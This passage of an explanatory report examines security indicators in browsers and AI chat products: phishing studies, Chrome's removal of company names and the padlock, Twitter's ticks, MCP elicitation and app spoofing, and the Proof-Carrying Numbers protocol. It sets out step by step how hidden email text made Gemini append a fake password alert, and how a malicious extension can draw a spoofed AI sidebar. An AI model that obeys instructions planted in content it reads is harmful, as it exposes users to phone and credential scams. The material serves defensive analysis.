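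The full-page warning stopped many more participants than the missing picture did, but they always saw the warning last, when the earlier oddities might already have made them suspicious. People using their own accounts were also more careful than those playing a role, which is a reason to be wary of laboratory studies where participants have nothing to lose.

### Green bars and fake windows

An ordinary website certificate shows only that its owner controls a domain. An *extended validation certificate* also names a legally registered company whose papers the issuer has checked. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for sites with these certificates and displayed the owner's details.

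For *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues asked 27 people in September 2006 to sort 12 websites into real and fake. Participants first got to know the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites. One group saw the green bar and read the browser help file's explanation of it, another saw the bar without an explanation, and the third never saw it.

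The fake sites included pages with lookalike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com with two v's in place of the w, and drawings of browser windows. Users could drag a drawn window around inside the page, and clicking its padlock opened invented certificate details.

Participants judged these fake windows legitimate 63% of the time. The rate was the same when the fake window had a different colour scheme from the rest of the computer, and most people struggled to see the difference even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Only three of the 27 participants rejected all the fake windows. Two had tried a function the researchers hadn't built, such as right-clicking, and the third distrusted every pop-up.

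The green bar didn't help people detect either kind of attack. Nobody who saw it without an explanation mentioned using any of the colours. People who read the help file accepted more fake windows than people who had never seen a green bar. The file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers assumed that every fake page would trigger one, so they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the page was genuine. The study had only 27 people in three groups, so this result rests on a handful of judgements. But the explanation is plausible, and it is a concern for any product that warns users about only some of its errors.

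Jackson and colleagues told their participants to look for fakes, so people who are just trying to pay a bill would probably do worse. Browsers have since changed their indicators, but participants in *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015) detected only 53% of the phishing sites, even though they too had been told to look for them.

### Hiding the company name from Chrome users

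By 2019 Chrome displayed the company's name beside the web address. To find out whether users relied on the name, Google researchers hid it from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version for two weeks in January and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports results from millions of installations in each group. None of the users had been asked to think about security.

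| On sites with a verified company name | Name shown | Name hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forms submitted, per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details accepted when offered | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Page visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Page visits on which the user opened the site information box | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Allowing for chance, hiding the company name could have reduced form submissions by at most about 0.3 per 100 visits, which is less than 1% of all submissions. People opened the information box attached to the name far more often when the name was visible, but they rarely did anything in the box, so many of those clicks may have been accidents or idle curiosity.

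Among the 20 most-visited sites with verified names, one had clearly fewer visits per user when the name was hidden. The researchers couldn't adjust that figure for how much each person browsed, so it may not mean much.

The experiment used the real sites at their real addresses, so a user who had typed in the bank's address had no reason to leave when the name was missing. The missing name might affect users more if something else also looked odd. Chrome also couldn't record whether a user hesitated or typed a throwaway password.

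In surveys, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions had the wrong country, such as Russia, beside the company's name. An attacker can cause this by registering a company with the same name abroad. A security researcher had already obtained a genuine certificate for a second "Stripe, Inc.", registered in a different American state from the payments company. The wrong country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of any group remarked on it, and one person who noticed it still thought it seemed legitimate.

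In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page with an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked which website it was, 85% said Google. The researchers tried six ways of making the real domain stand out in the address bar, and none made people significantly less willing to log in. Most of those who felt comfortable logging in said it was because the page looked familiar. One person felt very comfortable because they thought the address looked right for a Google page.

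### What the browser makers changed

Google acted on these results within months. On 8 August, O'Brien (2019) announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that Chrome 77 would move the company name into the box that opens when a user clicks the padlock. The Chromium project said the name didn't lead people to make safer choices, took up space, and could confuse them, as when the budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc." It acknowledged that no single study proves the names useless and based the decision on the research as a whole. Apple had already dropped the names from Safari, and Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* reported that Firefox would follow in October.

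The padlock lasted four years longer. It shows that the connection to the named domain is encrypted, so others on the network can't read or alter the traffic. Many people took it to mean that the site itself was safe. Google announced its replacement in May 2023, in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon*. According to the announcement, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google had redesigned the icon in 2016 because people misread it, but in its 2021 research only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant. Nearly all phishing sites also had the padlock. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* adds that the FBI had told the public in 2019 not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon.

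TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* quotes Google's other argument, that encryption had become normal. When few sites used encryption, the padlock drew attention to something unusual. Once nearly all sites used it, honest and dishonest alike, the padlock couldn't help anyone choose between them, and only a site without encryption stood out.

The replacement is a small picture of two sliders, known as the "tune" icon. According to Helme, in *It's been a really long time coming*, Google chose it partly because it doesn't imply that a site is trustworthy and is more obviously clickable. It reached desktop computers around September 2023. On iPhones, Google removed the padlock without replacing it.

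Google therefore removed the misleading symbol and stopped trying to teach people what it meant. Thompson and colleagues and Chromium's guidance both recommend warning people about problems rather than reassuring them when there are none. The earlier studies give some support for this. Jackson and colleagues' participants accepted lookalike addresses 48% of the time without a warning and 11% with one, though the pages with warnings imitated PayPal and the others imitated a bank none of them had heard of. Attackers also have less reason to copy a warning than a badge, although Chromium notes that tech support scammers display fake warnings to frighten people into paying.

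### The blue tick changes its meaning

People misread the padlock even though its technical meaning stayed the same. Many people had learned roughly what Twitter's blue tick meant, but then the company changed its meaning.

Twitter introduced the tick in 2009, after complaints about accounts that impersonated celebrities. Its staff gave it to prominent people and organisations once they had confirmed who ran the account. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the following month Twitter began selling the same tick for about $8 a month without checking buyers' identities. Within days someone had bought one for an account that posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The real company apologised for the confusion. Other buyers impersonated Nintendo and the basketball player LeBron James, and Twitter suspended sales.

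At that time, users could click on a tick to find out whether the account had it for being notable or for paying, but the two looked identical in the stream of posts. Chrome also put its verified names behind a click, which people seem to make rarely. Thompson and colleagues found that even when the name was on display, people opened the information box on one page visit in 400.

Twitter resumed selling blue ticks in December 2022 with some checks, and added gold ticks for businesses and grey ones for governments. In April 2023 it removed the old ticks from people who hadn't subscribed, but some celebrities found they still had one. Clicking the tick on the novelist Stephen King's profile brought up a statement that he had subscribed and confirmed his phone number. He said he had done neither, so even users who checked the explanation would have been misinformed.

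After these changes, Madelyne Xiao and colleagues at Princeton surveyed 299 Americans about the ticks. More than half misunderstood what an account needed to get a blue tick, and over 80% misunderstood the new gold and grey ones.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X sold "verified" status, shown by a blue tick, without meaningfully checking who was behind an account, which deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation. The law doesn't require platforms to verify users, but it forbids them to claim falsely that they have. The fine also covered failings over advertising records and researchers' access to data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

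The Commission's reasoning would also apply to a chat product that put a "verified" tick on its answers. Few users could find out what the company had checked, so the label would have to be accurate.

### Which failures to expect in chat

Chatbot users will almost certainly fail to notice missing marks too. The bank's customers had seen their picture at every login and had been told to stop if it was missing, yet nearly all of them went on. Few chatbot users get that much practice with a mark like "Sent 14:02". A model can also explain away a missing mark by writing that confirmations are running late today, as the bank's false maintenance notice did for the missing picture. This strengthens the case for displaying "No email has been sent" when the record is missing.

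Users will probably also read a mark as covering more than it does. They may take a tick on "Sent 14:02" to mean that the summary above it has been verified too. Chat products have an advantage over the padlock, which is a wordless symbol for a technical property, because a notice can state in plain English what happened. The words have to be specific, and users may still not read them, as happened with the company names in Chrome.

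Chat products are only partly exposed to imitation inside the content area. A website controls every pixel there, but a chat product's renderer can keep the model's ordinary replies from using its notice design. This protection doesn't work if the model can produce images or small web pages inside the chat, or if someone counterfeits the whole assistant. Reserving a design also doesn't stop rough copies. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study accepted windows in the wrong colour, so a user might well accept a tick and some bold type in place of the real design.

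A change of meaning is the easiest failure to avoid, because only the company can cause it. A product might at first tick only figures that its software has matched to a source, and later also tick figures that a second model merely found plausible. Users couldn't tell from the tick that the check had changed. If the check changes, the company should replace the mark with a different one, as Google did with the padlock.

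Chat users may look for a verified notice, even though almost nobody in the browser studies looked for a padlock. People in those studies wanted to read a balance or log in, and the security mark was a distraction. Someone who has just asked for an email to go to Ana wants to know whether it was sent, and can find out from the notice. The browser studies can't settle whether users will look for it, but they do suggest measuring what users do when the notice is missing, since designers would learn very little from asking whether users like or recognise it.

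The fixed panel of recent confirmations could help Copilot's users. It would work rather like Ctrl+Alt+Del, since the model couldn't draw in it, and it too would protect only people who remembered to use it.

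## Fake security alerts in Gemini summaries and fake AI sidebars

An attacker can exploit people's trust in an AI assistant by making it display a false message or by imitating its interface. In July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products, described an email that made Google's Gemini end its summary with a false password warning. In October, SquareX, a browser security company, showed that a browser extension could draw a copy of an AI browser's chat panel.

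### An email with an invisible instruction

Gmail's business customers can ask Gemini to summarise an email. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, explains how an attacker could take advantage of this:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that also contains text the recipient can't see, for example because it is white on a white background. This text tells Gemini to add a particular warning to its summary.
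2. The email needs no link or attachment, so spam filters find little to object to.
3. The recipient opens the email, sees only the visible part and asks for a summary.
4. Gemini receives the email's underlying code, which includes the invisible text, and follows the instruction.
5. The summary ends with a warning that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised and a phone number to call.

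The person who answers the phone can then ask for the victim's password. The attacker needs only the victim's email address, because Gemini itself writes the summary containing the fake alert and Gmail displays it in the usual place.

Figueroa thinks the trick worked partly because the invisible text claimed an administrator's authority. He doesn't compare this with plainer wording or say how often the trick succeeded, so it's unclear how much the claim of authority mattered. The news outlet Information Age reproduced the basic result in its own test, in which Gemini produced a password warning with a link, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*.

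0DIN rated the likely social impact as moderate because a spammer could send the email to many people, but each recipient would have to ask for a summary. Figueroa warns that the same technique applies wherever Gemini reads other people's text, including Google Docs and Drive search. Newsletters and automated support emails could also carry the invisible text, so it may come from a sender the recipient trusts.

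### Why the recipient couldn't trace the warning

If the visible email announces a new conference venue, the summary gives the venue and date, followed by the password warning. The recipient can check the venue and date against the email but will find nothing there about passwords. This makes the warning more convincing, because the sender apparently didn't write it and Google seems to be the most likely author.

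Gmail shows who sent an email, but everything in the summary appears under Gemini's name, whether it came from the email's visible text, came from its invisible text or was made up by Gemini. Asking Gemini about the warning wouldn't help, just as Brooks's demand for proof didn't, and the attacker's instruction might still be influencing the answer.

Figueroa suggests that AI companies add a feature that answers "Why was this line added?" It would help only if the product's software, not Gemini, worked out the answer. The software could, for instance, summarise the email several times, leaving out a different passage each time. If the warning disappeared only when the invisible passage was missing, that passage would be the probable source. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so the software would have to repeat the test to get a reliable result, and the extra computation would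 probably limit the feature to lines that a user asks about.

### What Google has done

When reporters asked about the attack in July 2025, Google referred them to a blog post about its defences. According to CyberMaterial's *Google Gemini Flaw Hijacks Email Summaries*, Google said it was strengthening those defences by attacking its own products, and that some further protections were on their way or already being introduced. Both that article and Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reported that Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in a real attack. Victims would be unlikely to notice such an attack, because the email looks harmless. Google is better placed to detect one because it can search the emails it handles for invisible instructions, but it didn't describe how it had looked.

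In June, Google (2025) had already explained that Gemini replaces unsafe links in its summaries with the words "suspicious link removed". This defence wouldn't have caught the warning in 0DIN's demonstration, which contained a phone number. Information Age got a link through, although Gemini may not have classed a link created for a test as unsafe.

Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* now describes broader measures. Gemini may leave suspicious material out of its response, decline to use any of the content, or notify the user of a security risk. Any of these could stop the attack if Google's software recognised the planted text. Google doesn't appear to have said whether Gemini now discards invisible text in every email, which would protect users more reliably than recognising suspicious wording.

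Attackers can also imitate the real notifications. The phrase "suspicious link removed" is especially easy to misuse because it appears in the middle of the summary. An attacker could get Gemini to write those words, followed by a phone number, and the reader might assume Google had checked the number and left it in.

### A fake panel beside the page

Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with a built-in assistant that answers questions in a sidebar. In SquareX's attack, the user talks to a copy of that sidebar.

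The attacker first needs an extension in the victim's browser, either a new one that poses as something useful, such as a password manager, or an existing one that the attacker has taken over. The extension needs permission to store data and to read and change the sites the user visits. So many popular extensions ask for broad site access that the request is unlikely to worry anyone. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* exaggerates when it says that no extension works without this access, since an extension can ask for access to only a few named sites.

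When the user opens a new tab, the extension draws its own sidebar inside the page. It sends the user's questions to a real model (SquareX used Gemini) and displays the answers, changing them only on subjects the attacker has chosen. This makes the fake sidebar hard to detect by testing it. If the extension altered one answer in 200, someone who checked 20 answers would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

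The attack works even if Comet's model has no flaws, because the user's question never reaches that model. The model behind the fake sidebar may also be working properly, since the extension can alter its answer before the user sees it. Training Perplexity's assistant to resist every prompt injection would therefore not weaken the attack.

SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes three demonstrations.

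| What the user asked | What the fake sidebar supplied | What could still reveal the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to sell cryptocurrency on the exchange Binance | A link to a fake Binance sign-in page | A password manager that doesn't recognise the address and so doesn't offer the password |
| Which file-sharing site to use | A site that asks for full access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive | Google's permission page, which lists the access requested |
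| How to install Homebrew, a utility for Macs | Correct instructions, except for a command that gives the attacker control of the computer | The installation command on Homebrew's own site |

In the second demonstration, Google's permission page is genuine and accurately describes what the site wants. The user may click "Allow" anyway, because what looks like Comet's assistant has just recommended the site. In the third, the user copies the command and runs it outside the browser. OpenAI prevents the agent in Atlas from running code in the browser or installing extensions, but SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* points out that such limits have little effect when an attacker persuades the user to act.

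### How far to believe SquareX

SquareX has an interest in making extensions sound dangerous. On its page about the attack, it offers companies a free audit of their extensions and advertises its own browser extension as the solution. According to SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack*, the company published the findings on 16 October 2025 and said Perplexity hadn't replied to its report by then. SquareX has since demonstrated the attack on Atlas and says it also works on Brave, Edge and Firefox.

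Kaspersky's explanation comes from outside SquareX but relies on SquareX's experiments, and Kaspersky, like SquareX, sells security software. It called the attack "currently only theoretical". Kaspersky is more useful on the first step, getting the extension installed. It has repeatedly reported on malicious and suspicious extensions in Chrome's official store, including a group of 57 with a combined six million installations.

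Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the experiment. The technical claim hardly needs one, since an extension that can change any page can draw a panel on it. It is less certain how many people would fall for the panel. The claim that the copy looks and works exactly like the original comes from SquareX, which made the copy. The earlier experiment with fake browser windows suggests that most users would accept the fake panel, even if the colours were slightly wrong.

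A suspicious user could click the browser's own assistant button. The extension's panel is in the content area and the real one belongs to the browser, so the real one should open as a second panel. Few people would think to do this when an assistant that seemed to work was already on the screen.

A website can draw a fake sidebar without an extension, but only on its own pages. SecurityWeek considers the extension the more serious threat because it works on every site.

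### Which defence stops which attack

Four defences come up repeatedly in discussions of these attacks, and none of them stops both.

| Defence | False warning in a summary | Fake sidebar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove invisible text before the model reads the email | Stops the attack 0DIN demonstrated | No effect |
| Separate quoted material from the model's own words | Helps the user see that the sender didn't visibly write the warning | No effect, because the attacker designs the panel |
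| Display security alerts only in the frame | Helps users who know the rule | No effect on false links and commands |
| Limit where extensions can draw | No effect | Stops extensions on sites they can't access, but not a site's own fake |

A filter that removes only white text from an email would miss text that an attacker has shrunk, moved off the screen, or made near-white on a white background. Giving the model only what a person would see in the displayed email is more reliable. Even then, the attacker could put the instruction in small print at the bottom of a long newsletter, where someone who wanted a summary wouldn't read it.

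If a summary puts the sender's words in one box and Gemini's in another, the false warning will appear in Gemini's box, which may make it look more official. A better design would link each sentence of the summary to the visible passage it came from and mark any sentence that has none.

A browser could protect users from fake sidebars by restricting each extension to the sites it needs. For example, an extension that finds discount codes could be allowed on shopping sites but not on pages about cryptocurrency. But translation tools and ad blockers need to change pages everywhere, and the browser can't easily distinguish a translator's panel from a fake assistant. Companies can approve extensions one by one, as SquareX recommends, but people at home have only the extension store's checks and their own judgement.

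### When the user believes the sentence anyway

Even if Google displayed security alerts only in the frame of the Gmail window, a Gemini summary could still contain a fake warning that the user's password had been compromised. The design would protect only users who knew that real alerts appear only in the frame, remembered this while worrying about their account, and trusted it more than a specific warning with a phone number.

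Suppose 1,000 people read the false warning and 200 of them would normally call the number. If 30% of those 200 know the rule and half of that group remember it in time, 30 people don't call and 170 still do. These figures are invented, but the studies of padlocks and company names give little reason to expect much better. An attacker could also avoid the rule by having Gemini write, in plain prose that doesn't look like an alert, that the sender's IT department wants everyone to confirm their password by phone.

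The product therefore has to deal with the sentence itself as well as where it appears. Figueroa proposes scanning Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or hiding any matches. Hiding them could do more harm than good. Suppose that of a million summaries, 20 contain a planted warning and 10,000 legitimate ones mention a phone number and something urgent, such as a bank's fraud notice or a hospital appointment. A filter that hid the matches in all of them would remove information from 500 legitimate summaries for every planted warning it caught.

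A narrower check would compare the phone number in the summary with the visible email. An honest summary almost always takes its numbers from there, while the number in 0DIN's demonstration appeared only in the invisible text. The software could also check the account's records and add a system statement below any sentence about a compromised password, much like the "No report has been sent" notice that would have helped Brooks:

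> Google has not issued a security alert for this account today.

This would contradict the warning right where the user was reading it. It wouldn't prove that the password was safe, since Google might have missed a break-in.

### Which service is asking?

Assistants increasingly connect to outside services, which creates another way for a stranger's words to look like the assistant's. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for these connections. The outside service runs a *server*, and the chat product acts as the *client*. If a user asks an assistant to order flowers, for example, the florist's server may need to request a delivery address. MCP calls this kind of request *elicitation*.

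The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, requires the client to make clear which server is asking for information and to give the user a clear way to decline (Model Context Protocol, *Elicitation*, 2026). The June 2025 version only recommended this (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers also can no longer start a request whenever they like, and now ask for information as part of their answer to a request from the client (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

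MCP treats ordinary details and secrets differently. The florist's server can ask for an address through a form in the chat, and the user can review and change the answer before sending it. The server must not use the form to ask for a password, an access key or payment credentials, and must send a link to a web page for those instead. The client must show the full URL and get the user's consent before opening the page. It must also open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from seeing what the user types.

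When the user agrees to open the page, the client records the response "accept". This records only the user's agreement, so a product that then displayed "Payment complete" would be making a false system statement based on a genuine record. The client gets the outcome by repeating its original request to the server. An earlier version of MCP had a separate completion message, but the current version dropped it.

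An attacker can deceive someone with a genuine link from a genuine server. In an example from the specification, Alice asks a server to connect to an outside account and receives a link for approving the connection. She tricks Bob into opening it. Bob approves what he thinks is his own connection, and the server gives Alice access to his account. Bob couldn't have discovered the problem by checking the link's address, because it was correct. The specification therefore requires the server to check that the person who opens the link is the one who started the request.

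The rule about naming the server also has a weakness, because MCP encourages servers to identify themselves in each result, and a malicious server could choose a name like "Google Security". The server also writes the message explaining why it needs the information. The client can identify the connection the request came through, so it can show the server's address or the name the user gave it during setup. MCP lets each application decide how the request looks, so users who learn to recognise it in one product may not recognise it in another.

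The rule only identifies servers that make formal requests, so a malicious server can also avoid it by returning an ordinary result with a planted instruction that makes the model ask for the user's password. The user would see a question from the assistant, with no server's name attached, just as Gmail users saw a warning from Gemini.

Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), two of MCP's lead maintainers, announced plans for two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, so these rules could change again soon.

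### Interfaces from outside services

MCP Apps, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol, lets a server supply a small interactive page, such as a map or an order form, that appears inside the chat. Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several other products support it, according to the protocol's overview.

The chat product must display the page in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area of the screen. Code in the sandbox can't read the surrounding conversation, change the rest of the window or take the product's stored login data. The page can contact only the internet addresses the server has declared, so by default it can contact none. The server must also provide the page's template in advance so the product can inspect it. However, a harmless-looking template with a space for text can display whatever the server sends later.

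The sandbox limits what the page can access, but *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the proposal for the extension, acknowledges that these pages can still display misleading content. It advises products to show clearly where the sandbox begins and ends. A month before the July 2026 version came out, the security company Akamai also warned about deceptive content and phishing, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026).

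Other parts of the proposal make those boundaries harder to see. The chat product can share its fonts and colours with the page, including those it uses for success messages and warnings. The page can ask to appear without a border or to fill the whole screen. A dishonest page could therefore display "Sent 14:02" in the style that the renderer reserves for notices. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the product can refuse these requests because it has final control over its own interface. It would be sensible for the product to keep a strip with the server's name above the page, even in full-screen mode, and to withhold the colours it uses for its own notices.

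A page can also add a message to the conversation in the user's role. The product may ask the user first, but Salomon and colleagues don't require it to. If it doesn't ask, "Yes, send it" could appear on the user's side of the chat even though the user never typed it. The page can also send the model background information, which the product doesn't have to show the user. If the model repeats a false claim from that information, the user will have as little chance of tracing it as the people who read 0DIN's password warning. Products could prevent this by labelling every message a page sends and letting the user open the information it gave the model.

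## Proof-Carrying Numbers: a verified mark for each figure

A chatbot can fetch the right figure from an outside service and still print the wrong one. For example, it may receive 5.7% from a database and write 6%, and a link to the database makes the 6% look better supported than it is. Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN) is a 2025 World Bank protocol for catching such errors. The model labels each number with the record it came from, and the product's software checks the number against that record before showing a verified mark. An earlier method had the model leave out the numbers.

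### Pointing at the data

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called SymGen. The model receives a table of data and writes the name of a field wherever a value belongs. In a basketball report, it might write `visitor.city`, which ordinary software replaces with "Portland". A reader who hovers over a number in the finished report sees which field supplied it. Because the software fills in the values, the model can't miscopy a digit. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the software can print "undefined".

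The model can still name the wrong field, but in basketball reports GPT-3.5 chose the right one 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. A simpler method searched the finished text for each value in the table and linked it to the matching field. It was right only 35% of the time on GPT-3.5's reports and 46% on GPT-4's. Basketball tables repeat many small numbers, so a 7 might be rebounds, assists or fouls.

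Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested whether the links helped people by asking 60 online participants to each check four game reports against the statistics, two with links and two without. In the faulty reports, one reference pointed to a different field whose value was within 2 of the correct one. Participants were equally likely to identify errors with or without links, but felt 5% more confident when they had links. They also took 20% less time on average and found the task 14% easier. Participants earned a reward for each correct answer, so they may have been more patient than ordinary readers, who might not check at all if checking is slow.

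Links did help people catch errors in a different kind of text. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked phrases in AI-written summaries of medical notes to passages in the notes. Twenty people answered questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had made real mistakes. They got 70% right with the links and 12.5% without, and the links cut the time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. For summaries that experts had already checked, the improvement from 75% to 90% could be due to chance. SymGen's result may differ because its evidence was easier to find. Anyone can look up a player's points in a labelled table, but a patient may not know that "rhinopharyngitis" is the source of "sore throat and cough".

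These phrase links were less dependable than SymGen's, because the model added them after writing the summary. Medical experts found 129 of 159 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate a claim. SymGen's software uses the reference to fetch the value, so the number shown always matches the value it links to.

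Checking also gets harder as a model rewords its sources more freely. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* that, with freer rewording, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% and people took up to three times as long to check them. Numbers are easier to check because a program can compare them without interpreting the prose.

### From a database record to a badge

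PCN lets the model write the number and then checks it. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, uses the question of how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The process works like this:

1. The model asks a data service for the figure.
2. The service returns a *structured claim*, which is a database record with seven parts: an identifier, the indicator, the country, the year, the value, the unit and further details such as the version of the dataset. Here it is ⟨clm_7ef6, GDP growth, Philippines, 2024, 5.7, %, details⟩. The product's software keeps its own copy.
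3. The model writes its answer and puts the number inside a tag that names the record, for example `<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>`. Solatorio calls this a *claim-bound token*.
4. A *verifier*, an ordinary program, looks up the record and compares the two values.
5. If they match, the renderer adds a badge to the number.

A *policy* sets what counts as a match by allowing one or more of four rules. In this table, v is the number on the screen, converted to the record's unit, and r is the value in the record.

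| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | v = r | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | round(v, k) = round(r, k), where k is the number of decimal places | 6 for 5.7, with k = 0 |
| Alias | v × s = r for an approved scale s | 5.7K for 5,700, with s = 1,000 |
| Tolerance | r − m ≤ v ≤ r + m, and the text includes an approved word such as "about" | "about 5.75" for 5.7, with m = 0.1 |

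The margin m is max(δ, ρ × |r|), the larger of a fixed amount δ and a fraction ρ of the recorded value r. If δ is 0.1 and ρ is 1%, the margin for a recorded value of 5.7 is 0.1, because 1% of 5.7 is only 0.057. The margin for 500 is 5. Solatorio suggests requiring exact matches for drug doses, rounding to one decimal place for economic growth, and allowing a tolerance in journalism.

Each number then has one of three outcomes:

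| Outcome | Reason | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | The tag names a record and the number passes | A badge, with details of the source on hover |
| Bare | The number has no tag | The number alone |
| Flagged | The number has a tag but fails the check | A warning |

A correct 5.7 without a tag is bare, because the verifier doesn't know which record to compare it with.

The renderer, not the model, controls whether the badge appears. If the model could set the mark, "verified" would be more model-generated text. Under PCN, the mark is a system statement attached to a single number, and it means only that the number matches a specific record under the chosen rule.

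### Numbers that pass and shouldn't

With whole-number rounding, "6%" or "about 6%" is a reasonable way to report 5.7%. But the rounding rule rounds both values before comparing them. Since 6.4 also rounds to 6, it passes, as would nearly any value between 5.5 and 6.5. The user would see "the economy grew by 6.4%" with a genuine badge, although the recorded figure is 0.7 points lower and the .4 has no basis in the record.

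Rounding only the record and requiring v = round(r, k) fixes this. Then 6 passes and 6.4 fails. 5.7 still passes if the policy also allows exact matches. The flaw matters less at one decimal place, because a wrong number can differ from the record by at most about 0.1.

The exact rule has the opposite problem of flagging correctly rounded figures. In Solatorio's own demonstration, the database returned 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the software flagged it, though few readers would want more decimal places. The model also wrote that growth was "projected to be" 5.69%, but the figure wasn't labeled a projection in the data it received. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have given 5.69 a badge without checking the word "projected" beside it.

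Shortening a large amount can also make it fail verification. The sample instructions to the model include the Philippines' GDP in 2020, $361,751,145,451.597, which most writers would shorten to "$361.8 billion". The alias rule rejects that because 361.8 × 1,000,000,000 isn't exactly the recorded value. Rounding to decimal places doesn't help either, since $361.8 billion is about $49 million too high. A tolerance of 0.1% would accept it, but only if the model wrote "about". A policy for this kind of data needs a rule for rounding to the nearest hundred million.

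More seriously, the four rules compare only the values. The record also names the indicator, the country and the year, but no rule checks these against the sentence. If the model writes that Philippine unemployment was 5.7% and tags the number with the growth record, the number passes. It also passes in a sentence about Indonesia.

A reader could catch this by hovering over the badge and seeing "GDP growth, Philippines, 2024", but most probably wouldn't. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people inspected ChatGPT's sources more often than other chatbots', yet hovered over only about 22% of its references and clicked about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

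Software could check whether the record's country and year appear in the sentence, but it would have trouble with phrases like "the country" and "a year earlier". A second model would handle these better but make its own mistakes. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 97% of the claims that could be traced to the evidence, but 11 of the 102 claims it accepted were wrong. Of the 52 claims that both it and a rule-based checker accepted, 51 were traceable. This suggests letting the second model withhold a badge from a number that passed the rules, but not give one to a number that failed them. Some correct numbers would lose their badges as a result.

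### What the guarantees leave out

Solatorio proves several properties of PCN, most of which follow directly from how the verifier works. *Soundness* means that every number the verifier marks as verified matches a record under the policy, but the record itself may be false or may not come from the World Bank. *Data AI Chatbot*, the documentation for the World Bank's open-source chat program, invites other teams to connect the program to their own data. A badge in one of those versions would show only that a number matches that team's data, so a dishonest server could return a false growth rate of 9.9% and get a real badge for it.

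Read literally, the soundness theorem requires only a match with some record in the retrieved set, not necessarily the one named in the tag. Solatorio's sample code looks up the named record, and this stricter check is better given how badly matching by value alone did on the basketball tables.

PCN is also *fail-closed*, meaning a number gets no badge if its tag is missing, its record is unknown or its value fails the check. The number still appears on the screen, so PCN doesn't protect a user who ignores badges.

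This protection also makes PCN depend on the model to tag its numbers. If the model leaves correct numbers untagged, they look the same as invented ones, and a missing badge becomes weak evidence of a mistake, as a missing notice would in Copilot. Solatorio reports that models produced tags with "reasonable recall" in early experiments but gives no figures. A product could find untagged numbers with a simple search and prompt the model to tag them before showing the answer, but the model might pick any record with the right value just to satisfy the request.

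PCN doesn't yet cover calculated values. If growth rose from 5.5% to 5.7%, both figures might have records, but the 0.2-point increase wouldn't. The software also has nothing to compare when the model writes that exports "doubled". SymGen can handle some calculations, because the model can write a sum of two fields for the software to calculate.

*VeriFin* (2026) checks calculated figures in finance. It takes the facts from company filings, determines the required calculation independently of the model's answer, and accepts the answer only if the facts and calculation support it. In 18 experimental settings, every accepted answer whose correctness was known was right. In one setting, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones from the same pool. A similar check could extend PCN to percentages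 and totals, but someone would first have to define each calculation. For example, "average growth" over five years has more than one reasonable definition.

### A tick the model types itself

Another theorem concerns spoofing. If the model types a tick, the word "verified" or the HTML code for a badge, the verifier's result doesn't change. The World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses*, on the project's website, puts it as "models cannot self-award trust". That is true of the label inside the software, but the user sees only the screen:

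> The Philippine economy grew by 6.4% ✓ in 2024.

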